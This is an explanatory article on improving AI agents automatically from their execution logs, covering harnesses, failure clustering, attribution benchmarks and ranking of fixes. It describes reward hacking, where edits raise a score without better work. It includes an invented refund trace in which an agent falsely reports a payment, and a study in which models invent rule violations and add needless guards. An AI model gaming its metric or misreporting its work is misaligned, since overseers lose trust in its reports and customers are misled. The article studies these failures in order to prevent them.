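# Improving AI agents automatically from their execution logs, and the risk that they learn to game the metric

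## Agents, their harnesses and their execution logs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers and process routine requests. When an agent keeps failing in the same way, its developers can often fix the problem without retraining the model, by rewriting its instructions, changing a tool, or adding a check to the code that runs it. Since 2023, researchers have automated more and more of this work with systems that collect the logs of past runs, search them for recurring failures, write candidate fixes and keep the ones that raise a score. Some fixes raise the score without improving the agent's work, and an automatic system that finds such a fix will usually keep it.

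### The model and what surrounds it

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a file or make a payment. The *harness* is everything editable around the model that makes such actions possible: prompts, stored instructions, tools, memory, control code and checks. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and credits it to a series of articles from the software company LangChain in early 2026.

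*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides the harness into four parts. Context management selects the instructions and history given to the model at each step. Agent control limits the number of steps, breaks repetitive loops and hands subtasks to other agents. The action interface turns the model's output into commands, file edits or clicks, and trims the results. When the model signals that it has finished, verification and recovery code runs tests and returns any failures to the model for repair.

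The same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing the harness around one fixed model produced a sixfold performance gap on a single benchmark. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the most common failures (quitting before testing, repeating a failed command) vary more with harness design than with model family. They also report that an agent can use ten times as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers bill by the token.

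The terminology is still unsettled. Some authors use "scaffold" for what developers assemble before a run and "harness" for the software that executes it, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that agents rebuild much of the scaffold while they run, so the distinction fails. An older meaning of "harness" causes more confusion. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes that in classic machine learning the word means an evaluation suite. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real software bugs, still uses it for the software that runs its tests. In the newer sense, the harness excludes the scoring software, so an optimiser that may edit the harness should not be able to edit the scoring.

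### The log of a failed run

A *trace*, or trajectory, is the log of one run: messages, tool calls, tool results and outcome. A developer can learn from an agent's code what the agent is able to do, but only the trace shows what it did with a particular input. Crowder (2026), in *The agent improvement loop starts with a trace*, builds a whole method of development on that difference. (The guide comes from LangChain, which sells software for collecting traces.)

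The trace below is invented. An online shop runs an agent that handles refund requests. Its instructions are to allow refunds within 30 days of delivery and to close each ticket promptly.

| Step | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task | A customer reports that the kettle in order 1182 arrived broken and asks for a refund |
| 2 | Tool call | `get_order(order=1182)` |
| 3 | Tool result | Kettle, $40; lamp, $55; delivered 12 days ago |
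| 4 | Tool call | `issue_refund(order=1182, amount=40)` |
| 5 | Tool result | Error: request incomplete |
| 6 | Tool call | `issue_refund(order=1182, amount=40)` |
| 7 | Tool result | Error: request incomplete |
| 8 | Message sent | Tells the customer that $40 is on its way |
| 9 | Tool call | `close_ticket(status="resolved")` |
| 10 | Outcome | Payment records show no refund; score 0 |

The log shows that the agent sent the same faulty request twice, got the same error both times, and then announced a payment that had not happened. It does not show what caused the error. Suppose the payment software requires an item number because the order holds two items, but the refund tool's description never mentions one. Whoever diagnoses the failure would have to find that requirement in the tool's code. The log also does not explain step 8. The model may have mistaken the error for a delay, or it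 may have given the instruction to close tickets promptly more weight than the error message. Many traces include the model's written reasoning, which would help here, but this one does not. It also ends when the ticket is closed, so the customer's second, angrier message is missing. A single trace also cannot show whether the agent does this regularly or did it only once.

In step 10, an *evaluator* turns the run into a score. This evaluator is a verifier, which is fixed code that checks the outcome, as unit tests check a program. An evaluator can also be a human rater or a second language model acting as a judge. Crowder recommends code where a clear right answer exists and a model judge for qualities such as tone or helpfulness, but warns that a legal research agent citing plausible but inaccurate precedents might fool a model judge. Changing the evaluator can reverse the result of a run.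 If the shop had scored its agent by the share of tickets marked "resolved", the failed refund would have counted as a success.

### The loop and the quantity it maximises

An automatic improvement system starts by running the agent on a batch of tasks and storing the traces. Say the shop replays 200 old tickets and 30 of them fail. The system groups failed runs that seem to share a cause, and finds 12 in which the agent reported a refund after the payment software had rejected it. It then ranks the faults to repair, putting this one ahead of a fault that appeared once. A *proposer*, the model that reads the evidence and writes candidate edits, drafts changes to the harness. One candidate adds the item number to the tool's description. Another blocks the agent from closing a ticket as refunded until the payment record shows the refund. The system tests each candidate by running the edited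 agent again, preferably on some tickets whose traces the proposer has never seen. A fixed rule, the acceptance gate, determines whether to keep or discard the edit, and the next round starts from the resulting harness.

In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an automatic loop to edit the harness around MiniMax M2.5, a language model, using 64 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. The agent's original instructions were to begin by inspecting its workspace and finding the smallest relevant place to edit. One accepted edit was simply an instruction to identify the required output file and create a first version as early as possible. This and two other edits raised the pass rate from 42.2% to 53.9%. The model and the evaluator stayed the same throughout, so the researchers could credit the gain to the harness.

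In symbols, let *M* be the fixed model and *h* a harness. Let *x* be a task drawn from *D*, the distribution of tasks the agent will meet. Running *M* inside *h* on *x* produces a trace *τ*, and the evaluator gives it a score *R*(*τ*), often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. With *C*(*τ*) for the tokens the run consumes and *B* for the budget per task, the problem is

$$
\max_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;\tau\sim P(\cdot\mid x;\,M,h)}\big[R(\tau)\big]
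\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(\tau)\big]\le B .
$$

The expectation averages over traces as well as tasks, because the same model in the same harness may act differently on two attempts at one task. The maximisation is over *h* alone, so the weights of *M* stay fixed. Shah and Kathrotia state the objective in this form and add the acceptance gate as a second constraint. Lee and colleagues give the version without a budget. Ordinary training computes a gradient and follows it. The optimiser cannot do this because *h* consists of text and code, so it has to write a new harness and try it.

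Nobody can calculate that expectation, because *D* includes tasks that have not arrived yet. The optimiser works with an average over *n* sample tasks:

$$
\hat{J}(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R(\tau_i).
$$

In the harness searches in *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), *n* was 256, with one run per task. A small sample can lead to *overfitting*, where gains on the tasks used for improvement do not carry over to new tasks. For example, a proposer that has read the kettle trace might write a rule about kettles. *RRSI* (Lee, 2026) reports gains of up to 14.1 points on the tasks used for the search and up to 4.7 on five other benchmarks, even with a method designed to limit overfitting. These are best cases on different tests, so their ratio means little, but the best gain was smaller on the other benchmarks, as expected.

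*R* itself is also a problem, which a larger sample would not fix. The shop wants customers to receive what its policy entitles them to and to be treated honestly and civilly. It can measure whether a payment record shows the right amount. *R* is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality actually wanted. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured score without a matching gain in the intended result. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates two broad and overlapping sources of it. The scoring rule may be wrong, as when the shop counts closed tickets and an edit makes the agent close them faster. Or the rule may be sound but the agent's environment too permissive, as when the agent is allowed to change the payment record that the verifier reads. Neither case requires any intention to cheat. An agent that closes tickets quickly is doing what the score rewards, which is an instance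 of Goodhart's law.

Testing a harness on new tickets will reveal overfitting, because its score will drop, but it may not reveal reward hacking. If the evaluator counts closed tickets, an agent that closes every ticket will score just as well on new ones.

### Why developers edit the harness and not the weights

Developers could improve the model instead. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which a model gathers or generates its own training data and then updates its weights, the numbers set during training. For many agents, this is expensive or impossible. Reinforcement learning adjusts weights using the score of each run. According to *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), it typically needs tens of thousands of runs to fit a new task, each run may involve expensive tool calls, and developers often cannot fine-tune the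 largest or best models. The paper's prompt optimiser beat a standard reinforcement learning method by 6% on average across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer runs. This is partly because a trace contains far more information than its score. For example, an error message can point to the faulty step, while a score of zero only shows that the run failed.

Harness edits are also easier to inspect than weight updates, which alter millions or billions of numbers and contain no readable line of text. A developer can read a new sentence in a prompt, ask what it is for, and delete it if it does harm. Zhang and colleagues describe the aim as "recorded, testable, and reversible changes".

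A better harness can also make a cheaper model good enough to replace a larger one. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that processes a company's budget requests. A large model handled 97.3% of the test cases correctly at $0.22 per query, while a small model in the same harness handled 75.0%. An automatic optimiser then gave the small model a fixed plan, a shorter list of tools and code that stops it from sending the same message twice. Its accuracy rose to 98.3%, at about 8% of the large model's cost. This was one of the better results. Across seven business tasks and three small models, the optimiser produced significant gains in 16 of 21 pairings and closed the gap to the large model in seven. It worked best on repetitive tasks and with small models that were already more capable.

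That last finding fits a limit that Kim and colleagues measured by directly comparing harness edits with weight updates on small models. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, harness search alone matched the best accuracy that weight training reached, with far fewer runs. On competition mathematics, harness search barely helped until a small weight update had improved the model. Alternating the two beat either one alone by 7.67 to 24.38 percentage points across the three domains tested. A harness can bring out ability the model already has and supply facts it lacks, but it seems to do little to make up for reasoning the model cannot do.

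### From stored lessons to rewritten code

This line of work began with *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), in which a model writes a short account of what went wrong after each failed attempt and adds it to the agent's memory for the next try. The agent eventually completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks, though it was retrying the same tasks rather than attempting new ones. Later that year, *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues) introduced a compiler that takes a metric, a few training inputs and a program built from several model calls, then searches for worked examples to add to the prompts to raise the program's score on the metric. *Trace is the Next AutoDiff* (Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan, 2024) used the full record of a program's execution to work out which prompt or piece of code to change, somewhat as neural-network training uses gradients, and updated prompts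 and code together. In GEPA, a 2025 method for reflective prompt evolution, a model reads traces, proposes new prompts and builds on a varied pool of the successful ones. By 2026, optimisers were rewriting the harness program itself. The proposer in Meta-Harness is a coding agent that searches the code, scores and traces of all earlier candidates. Lee and colleagues think this workflow became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough. In November 2026, NVIDIA published a guide to using its NeMo software for much of the same cycle, from production evidence to a prioritised list of issues, new tests, and changes to prompts, tools and harness code.

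## Finding failure patterns in the logs

The refund shop replayed 200 old tickets, and 30 failed. One failed run is weak evidence that the harness is at fault, because the same agent may pass the ticket on its next attempt. Suppose the agent makes a random mistake on one ticket in twenty, such as mistyping an order number. About 10 of the 30 failures would then be random mistakes, and a proposer that wrote a rule for every failed trace would add about ten rules that do little good.

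Shah and Kathrotia contrast such slips with structural faults in the harness, such as a shell that loses its working directory between commands. Both score zero, and an optimiser that reflects on one failure at a time cannot tell them apart. It therefore tends to write over-specific rules, and over many rounds the instruction file fills with rules that contradict one another. In a Meta-Harness experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, an optimiser barely improved on its starting point when it received only scores or short summaries of single runs. When it could search a folder of raw traces and earlier harness code, it could spot bottlenecks that recurred across dozens of runs.

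### Grouping failures by signature

Self-Harness, the loop that edited the harness around MiniMax M2.5, turns a pile of failed runs into groups by labelling each one. Zhang and colleagues call the label a failure signature. For a failed run *r* it has three parts:

$$
\phi(r) = (c, q, m).
$$

Here *c* is the verifier-level cause, meaning whatever the verifier finally rejected, such as a missing file or a timeout. The causal status *q* records how the agent's behaviour contributed to that rejection. The mechanism *m* describes the behaviour in terms general enough to apply to other tasks. If *F* is the set of failed runs, the cluster for a given signature contains every run that matches it exactly:

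$$
C_\phi = \{\, r \in F : \phi(r) = \phi \,\}.
$$

Four invented failures from the refund shop show what each part does. The wording of the labels is invented too.

| Run | What happened | Cause *c* | Status *q* | Mechanism *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The payment software rejects the kettle refund twice for lack of an item number; the agent announces the refund and closes the ticket | No refund recorded | Decisive | Treats a rejected call as done |
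| B | The same rejection for a toaster in a three-item order; the agent closes the ticket | No refund recorded | Decisive | Treats a rejected call as done |
| C | The agent looks up the delivery history until it runs out of steps | No refund recorded | Decisive | Repeats lookups without acting |
| D | The payment service is down all day; the agent closes the ticket anyway | No refund recorded | Contributory | Treats a rejected call as done |

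The verifier rejected all four runs for the same reason, so grouping by outcome alone would put them together, and a proposer might respond with a vague instruction to make sure refunds go through. Run C has a different mechanism and needs something like a limit on repeated lookups. Run D has a different causal status, because no refund could have gone through whatever the agent did, so only A and B share a signature.

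For each cluster, the system records its size, representative tasks, the symptoms the traces share, the verifier's evidence and the inferred mechanism, but no suggested fix. Zhang and colleagues separate describing failures from repairing them, and they want the proposer to work from a specific weakness rather than a coarse outcome such as "timeout".

Exact matching is mechanical, but it compares labels that depend on the system's interpretation of each run. If the system labels run A "ignores tool error" and run B "treats a rejected call as done", the two no longer match, and a recurring fault looks like two isolated ones. Matching can also be too strict. A check that blocks the agent from closing unpaid tickets would also have stopped the false assurance in run D, but D does not count towards the size of the cluster that would prompt such a check.

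### Comparing runs and tracing errors back

A second method looks for a task that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and compares the traces. Say the shop replays the kettle ticket five times. In two runs the agent looks up the item number and includes it, and the refund goes through. In the other three it leaves the number out, and the refund fails. The task and model are the same in all five runs, so the missing item number is an obvious candidate for the cause. The method can also compare traces across versions of the harness, when a task passes under one version and fails under the next. However, it requires extra runs and doesn't help with tasks that the agent always fails. Two traces also tend to differ in many ways that don't affect the result.

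Another approach is to start from the end of a failed run and work backwards. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HarnessFix, a system built on this idea. It first rewrites the trace as numbered steps, each with its role, its status and any effect on files or application data. It then adds data-flow links, which connect a step to the earlier text it reused, and control-flow links, which record which rule in the harness led from one step to the next. It also links the steps to the prompts, tool descriptions or lines of code that shaped them.

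In the paper's worked example, an agent had to send a payment request in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. At step 3 the agent read documentation that listed an email address as a required field, but at step 4 it sent the request without one. The harness caught the resulting error but recorded the call as a success. A completion check then accepted "success" as proof of progress and let the agent finish at step 6, although no payment request had been created.

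HarnessFix starts from the failed evaluation and the final step, follows the links back to collect a broad list of suspect steps, and then decides whether each one created the error, passed it on or failed to catch it. In this case, it traces the premature finish back to the hidden error message and the missing address. These causes suggest changing the harness to expose the error and to require evidence of a payment request before the agent may finish. Someone who saw only the final step might instead have told the agent to be more careful.

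HarnessFix also merges diagnoses across runs before it edits anything. Diagnoses that implicate the same part of the harness are candidates for merging, and a model combines them if their explanations and evidence point to the same flaw. This can match diagnoses that are worded differently, which exact matching would miss, but it relies more on the model to judge which flaws are the same.

The diagnosis stage seems worthwhile. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with summaries of the raw traces, the repairs helped less than half as much on each of four benchmarks. On GAIA, a set of research questions, the agent completed 43.3% of tasks with its original harness, 51.1% after repairs without the diagnosis stage, and 61.7% after the full procedure.

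Agents can also report on their own runs. In the systems that Shah and Kathrotia survey, the agent reviews its failed trace and names the tools or instructions that hindered it, and a verifier keeps only the claims with concrete support. These reports can reveal that a tool is hard to use, which pass-or-fail results don't show. The refund agent, for instance, might point out that it had filled in every field the tool's description mentioned. But an agent that mistook an error for a delay during the run may well make the same mistake when it reads the log.

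### Harness faults and model limits

A recurring failure may also reflect a limit of the model, which harness edits do little to overcome. Shah and Kathrotia propose a test that compares the model's reasoning with what happened over several attempts. The harness is at fault if the model identified the right fix, or solved the task at least once, but other attempts failed because a tool rejected the format of an edit or an earlier constraint dropped out of the context. If every tool call worked and the relevant information stayed in the context, yet all attempts failed on the substance of the task, they would not change the harness.

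The test is sensible but not decisive. Suppose the refund agent can see both dates but miscounts the days since delivery on every attempt. The test would attribute the failure to the model, yet a developer could fix it by adding a tool that subtracts dates. In Self-Harness, Zhang and colleagues use a more practical test, asking whether a change to an editable part of the harness could plausibly address the pattern. Their proposer skips clusters that seem to reflect unstable results, the difficulty of a particular task or the limits of the model. These judgments are still guesses, and the proposer is the same model that the agent runs on, so it has to guess its own limits.

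### How often models find the responsible step

All these methods rely on a model reading traces correctly. Benchmarks for *failure attribution* test this by having the model identify the decisive step, usually defined as the earliest error whose correction would have let the run succeed. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another overlooks a film in it at step 16, and the system reports five matches instead of six at step 19. The decisive step is 16, although the error only becomes visible at step 19.

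The example comes from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failures in systems where several agents work together. When Deng and colleagues gave three 2026 models the whole log and a single prompt, the models named the exact step at fault in 14.7% to 17.9% of cases. The DeFA method, which maps how each step used earlier results before it picks the step at fault, reached 52.7% at best. The benchmark is hard partly because its logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases.

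Newer benchmarks differ mainly in where their failures come from. *Who&When Pro* (2026) creates its 12,326 failed runs by replaying a successful run up to some point and then injecting one error, so the error that caused each failure is known. TraceElephant, introduced by Chen and colleagues, has 220 natural failures with complete logs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 natural failures that average 156 steps, with a median of 48 steps after the original error. The table gives the best published results on each benchmark, including those from *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains a small text classifier for the task.

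| Benchmark | Source of failures | Failures tested | Best exact-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro, all text runs | Injected | 6,257 | 90.9% (Duan and colleagues) |
| Who&When Pro, text sample | Injected | 300 | 80.3% (Deng and colleagues) |
| Who&When | Natural | 184 | 52.7% (Deng and colleagues) |
| TraceElephant | Natural | 220 | 33.3% (Chen and colleagues) |
| LongRCA Bench | Natural | 1,140 | 24.1% (Zhang and colleagues) |

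Injected errors are much easier to find than naturally occurring ones. When Duan and colleagues retrained their classifier on TraceElephant, its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 27.1%. Part of the drop is because TraceElephant has far fewer examples to learn from and its runs average about 27 candidate steps, against six in Who&When Pro. But the wording of a step can also reveal that an error was injected. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately, so it could not check a step against the rest of the run. It picked the faulty step in all 311 runs from one agent system in Who&When Pro, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs from another. On the same 311 runs, GPT-4.1 scored 58.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 57.2%.

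Which method ranks higher can even depend on whether the failures are injected or natural. On AFTraj, a benchmark that includes both, Xu and Gao's word-based classifier beat GPT-4.1 on injected errors, 65.7% to 48.1%, but lost on natural ones, 20.0% to 54.5%. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution on the single-agent runs of Who&When Pro as nearly saturated. Even if that is true of the benchmark, it may not hold for a company's own logs, where the failures are natural.

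Complete logs make it easier to find the step that caused a failure, so a harness that records too little is harder to repair. In Chen and colleagues' tests on TraceElephant, a model that could search the full log reached 30.3% step accuracy, and 33.3% when it could also rerun the system from a suspect step. Step accuracy fell to 19% when the log left out the inputs to each step, and to 17% when it also left out the task instructions and system description.

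HarnessFix reports higher accuracy. With its structured traces, it found the responsible step in 85.0% of 80 natural failures that annotators had labelled by hand, compared with 55.0% for raw traces. This improvement is good evidence that structuring the traces helps. The 85.0% is harder to compare with the other results, because even the raw traces did far better than the full logs in TraceElephant, which suggests that the cases were easier or the scoring was more lenient.

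People also find it hard to identify the step that caused a failure. When two annotators labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts reviewed the disagreements before settling the final labels. A failure in a long run may have several reasonable explanations, so *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores a ranking of steps, including those on which annotators only partly agree.

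An imperfect diagnosis can still be useful. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into Trace2Skill, a system that distils lessons from past runs into reusable written instructions, and accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the ordinary version of Trace2Skill. A loop that edits the harness also does not need to know the exact step that caused a failure if it gets the mechanism right. Grouping the diagnoses should help too, since random misreadings of 12 traces will tend to scatter across different labels. But if the model consistently picks the step where an error becomes visible instead of the step where it began, the wrong diagnosis will form a large and convincing cluster.

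### When the test is at fault

A run can fail even when the agent did nothing wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Hu, Shukla and Huang) lists ambiguous specifications, flaky tests and broken environments among the causes, and reference answers can be wrong too. Suppose the shop's payment records update overnight but the verifier reads them at noon. Every correct refund that morning would score zero. These failures would share a cause in the verifier and recur across dozens of tickets, so a search for patterns would rank them highly. A proposer might then tell the agent to send each refund again, and the shop would pay twice.

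*The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Yusen Hu's 2026 master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon, tested a method that builds up a playbook of lessons as the agent moves from task to task. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of varied tool-use tasks, Hu found no consistent improvement over agents that did not adapt, and the experiment could not explain why. Hu then built an automated audit that compared 74 frequently failed tasks with the benchmark's internals and actual traces. The audit found benchmark-related issues in all 74 tasks, and in 35 of them it also found agent issues that the evidence supported. For the other 39, it identified nothing in the agent for an optimiser to repair.

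Hu chose these tasks because agents often failed them, so the result does not estimate how much of Toolathlon is defective. A defect in a task also need not have caused every failure on it. The auditor was automatic and found a problem in every task it checked, so the result also depends on how often it raises false alarms. Even so, a loop that treats every score of zero as the agent's mistake would have learned many wrong lessons from these tasks.

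### Failures that never happened

Models can also report a fault when nothing has gone wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Phantom Guardrails*, using logs from a simple board game in which every move was tagged as legal or illegal. A proposer read the logs and chose from four possible additions to the harness. One blocked any "special-rule violation", which in the game's code meant illegal castling. The game could not produce this move unless the researchers inserted it by hand, so they knew the right answer in advance and could use fixed code to check every violation the proposer reported.

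Five models each made 12 proposals on each of three sets of logs. They correctly switched on the guard in all 60 proposals when the logs contained inserted castling violations, and in none when the logs contained only unremarkable legal games. In the third set, every move was again legal, but some games happened to repeat a square. The models switched on the guard in 15 of these 60 proposals and cited violations that had not occurred. In one explanation, a model cited repeated moves "which likely violate a special-rule", although the log marked each of those moves as legal.

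The rate differed widely between models. GLM-5.1 produced 11 of the 15 cases in its 12 runs. Qwen3.7-max produced three and DeepSeek-V4-pro one, while the other two models invented nothing. In a later test of three more models, only one invented anything, in 2 of its 12 runs.

Wang and colleagues then changed the set-up one element at a time and found that these single proposals went wrong only under three conditions together:

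- **A pattern that resembles a known rule.** Repeated squares recall real board-game rules about repetition. Three other regularities, such as moves that shared a column, produced no invented failures in 180 runs.
- **An open-ended set of rules.** One added sentence, stating that the legality tags were authoritative and the rules complete, cut the count from 15 to 0 of 60.
- **An instruction that assumes failures.** The original prompt told the model that it was looking at "failing games" and should remove the failures. A neutral request for whatever guards the games warranted also gave 0 of 60.

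Harness optimisers often meet the last two conditions by design, because their job is to remove failures and nobody can list every way an agent might go wrong. The risk probably grows as a loop improves the agent, because the optimiser is still told to fix failures when few real ones remain.

The researchers also ran the proposers in a loop that could add guards but never remove them, and that accepted any addition that did not lower the score. The phantom guard was present in 1 of 60 harnesses after the first round and in 11 after the fourth, even though the prompt was neutral and reported a perfect score in every round. DeepSeek-V4-flash, which had invented nothing in single proposals, added the guard in 5 of its 12 loops, so the role of adding things seems to create its own pressure to invent. Once added, the guard changed no result, so it could not lower the score.

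A stricter rule, which required the score to rise, let the guard through in 2 of 60 loops on logs that also contained real failures. Both times, the guard was in a batch with useful fixes that raised the score. A third rule required the proposer to cite a game with a real failure that the guard would stop, and a fixed program checked the claim. This rule kept the guard out completely, and all 60 loops still adopted the real fixes.

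This was one small game with a ready-made menu, and its phantom guard did not harm play. In the refund shop, an unnecessary guard could delay legitimate refunds. The shop also has no code that lists every possible failure, so it could not copy the last rule exactly. It could still require each diagnosis to cite particular runs and check that the cited error appears in their logs. This check is easy for the kettle ticket, because the payment software's rejection appears at steps 5 and 7.

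## Ranking the candidate fixes

After grouping its failures, a system has to choose which group to work on first, because every attempted repair uses model calls and test runs, and the budget often runs out before all the faults have been addressed. Starting with the group that has the most failed runs can waste that budget, since it may be a group that no edit can fix, or one that does little harm.

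### Count, chance of repair and harm

Suppose the refund agent handles a new batch of 200 tickets and fails on 60 of them (all the numbers are invented). In 30 runs, it times out waiting for a slow payment service. In 24, it pays a customer who is entitled to a refund but skips the required receipt check. In the other 6, it pays refunds that the policy forbids. The developers then estimate how likely an edit is to fix each type of failure. They estimate only a 10% chance of fixing the timeouts, because the payment service is outside the harness.

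| Failure pattern | Failed runs | Chance that a fix works | Expected runs repaired | Value if an unauthorised refund counts as ten failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeouts | 30 | 10% | 3 | 3 |
| Missed receipt checks | 24 | 50% | 12 | 12 |
| Unauthorised refunds | 6 | 80% | 4.8 | 48 |

Ordering by count puts timeouts first. Ordering by the expected number of repaired runs puts receipt checks first and timeouts last. If the shop counts one unauthorised refund as ten ordinary failures, unauthorised refunds come first by a wide margin. In symbols, the value of working on pattern *k* is

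$$
V_k = n_k\,p_k\,w_k ,
$$

where *n* is the number of failed runs, *p* the chance that a fix works and *w* the harm of one such failure compared with an ordinary one. The formula assumes that a working fix repairs every run in its group.

The shop does not need an exact figure for *w*, because unauthorised refunds rank above receipt checks whenever *w* is more than 2.5 (2.5 × 4.8 = 12). Leaving harm out is also a judgement, because it sets every weight to 1 and so treats a forbidden payment and a skipped check as equally bad. The ranking therefore reflects a view of what good work is before the proposer writes any edits.

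The count also depends on how failures are classified, because one run can fail in several ways. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing faults planted in running services, sorted 1,948 failures into classes. In 756 of them, the agent said it had finished while the service was still outside its limits. That class shrank to 466 when each failure could belong only to the first class whose rule it met. Some systems also adjust the count for knock-on effects. For example, the method in *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) gives extra weight to components early in the process that many others depend on.

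The chance of repair is usually a model's guess. In Self-Harness, Zhang and colleagues rank clusters by size and "estimated actionability", neither of which measures harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives harm more weight. It uses frequency to help decide which failure classes to measure first, but bases the final priority on consequence and repair cost.

### Keeping rare failures on the list

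A rare failure can disappear before anyone ranks it. Self-Harness excludes patterns with weak support, which avoids fixes for random slips but could also discard a serious fault that has occurred only once. Standard clustering methods such as k-means force every failure into a fixed number of groups, so a single unauthorised refund might be grouped with missed receipt checks.

*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) keeps groups with only one member so that larger groups do not absorb rare but critical failures. Each group has a severity level, a shared cause, example traces and a suggested direction for the fix. The system then prompts its optimising model to favour larger and more severe groups. These two criteria conflict in the refund shop, where the most serious group is also the smallest, so the model has to decide how to weigh them.

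On a set of questions about telecom networks, the full system reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 68.6% when it worked from individual errors without grouping them. This is good evidence for grouping, but little evidence about whether the system keeps rare failures from being neglected, because accuracy counts every failure equally. The acceptance gate also uses accuracy, so a severe failure can move up the ranking and still count as only one wrong answer when the system decides whether to keep the fix.

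### Spending test runs on unsolved patterns

A ranking also goes out of date as the harness improves. Once an edit has fixed the receipt checks, further runs on those tickets give the optimiser little new information. *ActiveSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of what to work on next as a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem named after a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each failure pattern is one machine, or arm. In each round, which uses at most three tasks, the system either works on a known pattern or runs untried tasks that may reveal new ones.

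When the system decides to work on a known pattern, a model first rates every pattern from 0 to 1 on four questions. Severity, *s*, is whether the failure still occurs under the current harness. Fixability, *f*, is whether an edit could address it, and breadth, *b*, is how widely a repair would help. Side-effect risk, *r*, is the danger that the edit breaks something else. The score is their average, with the risk inverted:

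$$
\phi = \frac{s+f+b+(1-r)}{4}.
$$

The system then draws a pattern at random, with probability proportional to exp(*φ*/0.15). A pattern that scores 0.3 higher than another is about seven times as likely to be drawn, but patterns with low scores can still be drawn.

The refund shop's failures show that this score ignores harm and can rate a nearly unfixable failure highly. All three patterns still occur, so each gets a severity of 1, and for simplicity the side-effect risk is 0. Fixability is the chance that a fix works, and breadth is the size of the group relative to the largest. Receipt checks then score 0.825, timeouts 0.775 and unauthorised refunds 0.75, which gives them 43%, 31% and 26% of the draws. Unauthorised refunds come last because "severity" here measures whether a failure persists, not how much harm it does. Timeouts score well despite being nearly unfixable because high ratings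 make up for a low one in an average. In the product formula, low fixability reduces the whole value.

The method is effective at raising benchmark scores. Park and colleagues added it to an existing optimiser, AutoSaddler, which took tasks in a fixed random order. The pass rate rose from 55.4% to 59.8% on GAIA2, a benchmark set in a simulated smartphone, and from 72.5% to 80.0% on 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. When every pattern received the same score, the results fell to 55.3% and 72.5%, so the gain depended on the ranking. A simpler rule, which favoured patterns that had most often survived earlier fixes, reached 56.7% on GAIA2.

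Ranking raised the optimiser computation cost of each proposed edit on GAIA2 to $11.44, compared with $7.87 for AutoSaddler alone. The total cost was still lower because the system wasted fewer runs. Reaching 58.5% on the development tasks cost $298 with ranking and $1,360 with AutoSaddler alone.

A failure pattern should stay on the list even if the agent passes the affected tasks once. In one case, the agent kept giving wrong totals because it had not looked through all the relevant sources. The system selected this pattern three times, but each time the agent happened to pass the tasks, so there was nothing to repair. The ranking model kept the priority high because no edit had addressed the cause. The failure later appeared in more tasks, and the resulting edit raised the best development score from 61.5% to 63.1%.

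Across the whole GAIA2 run, however, the system selected only 19 of the 35 patterns it found. Fixing some of the 35 may also improve the benchmark score more than it helps users. In one of the earliest patterns, the agent's notifications were more specific than the short messages in the reference answers. A user might prefer the extra detail, but the evaluator recorded a failure, so the pattern became a candidate for repair. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no independent safety filter and no way to detect reward hacking. They recommend treating safety signals as separate constraints or review criteria. For the refund shop, that could mean fixing every unauthorised refund before ranking anything else.

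### A ranked list for a financial analyst

OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (May 2026) is a runnable notebook that turns one agent's traces into a ranked list of changes. The agent reviews a fictional software company for a possible buyer. Some of the company's files contradict each other. The board's presentation reports $43.0 million in annual recurring revenue, while the finance department's figure is $36.9 million. The agent answers five questions on topics such as cash, revenue and security, and the notebook stores a trace of each run.

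Each trace then receives two kinds of feedback. The first is simulated human feedback, with one comment per question hardcoded in the notebook. The second is a model's observations on the answers. A model uses all this to write five tests that combine exact text checks with a model judge. The agent passes all five, which is unsurprising because the model wrote the tests after seeing the answers they would score.

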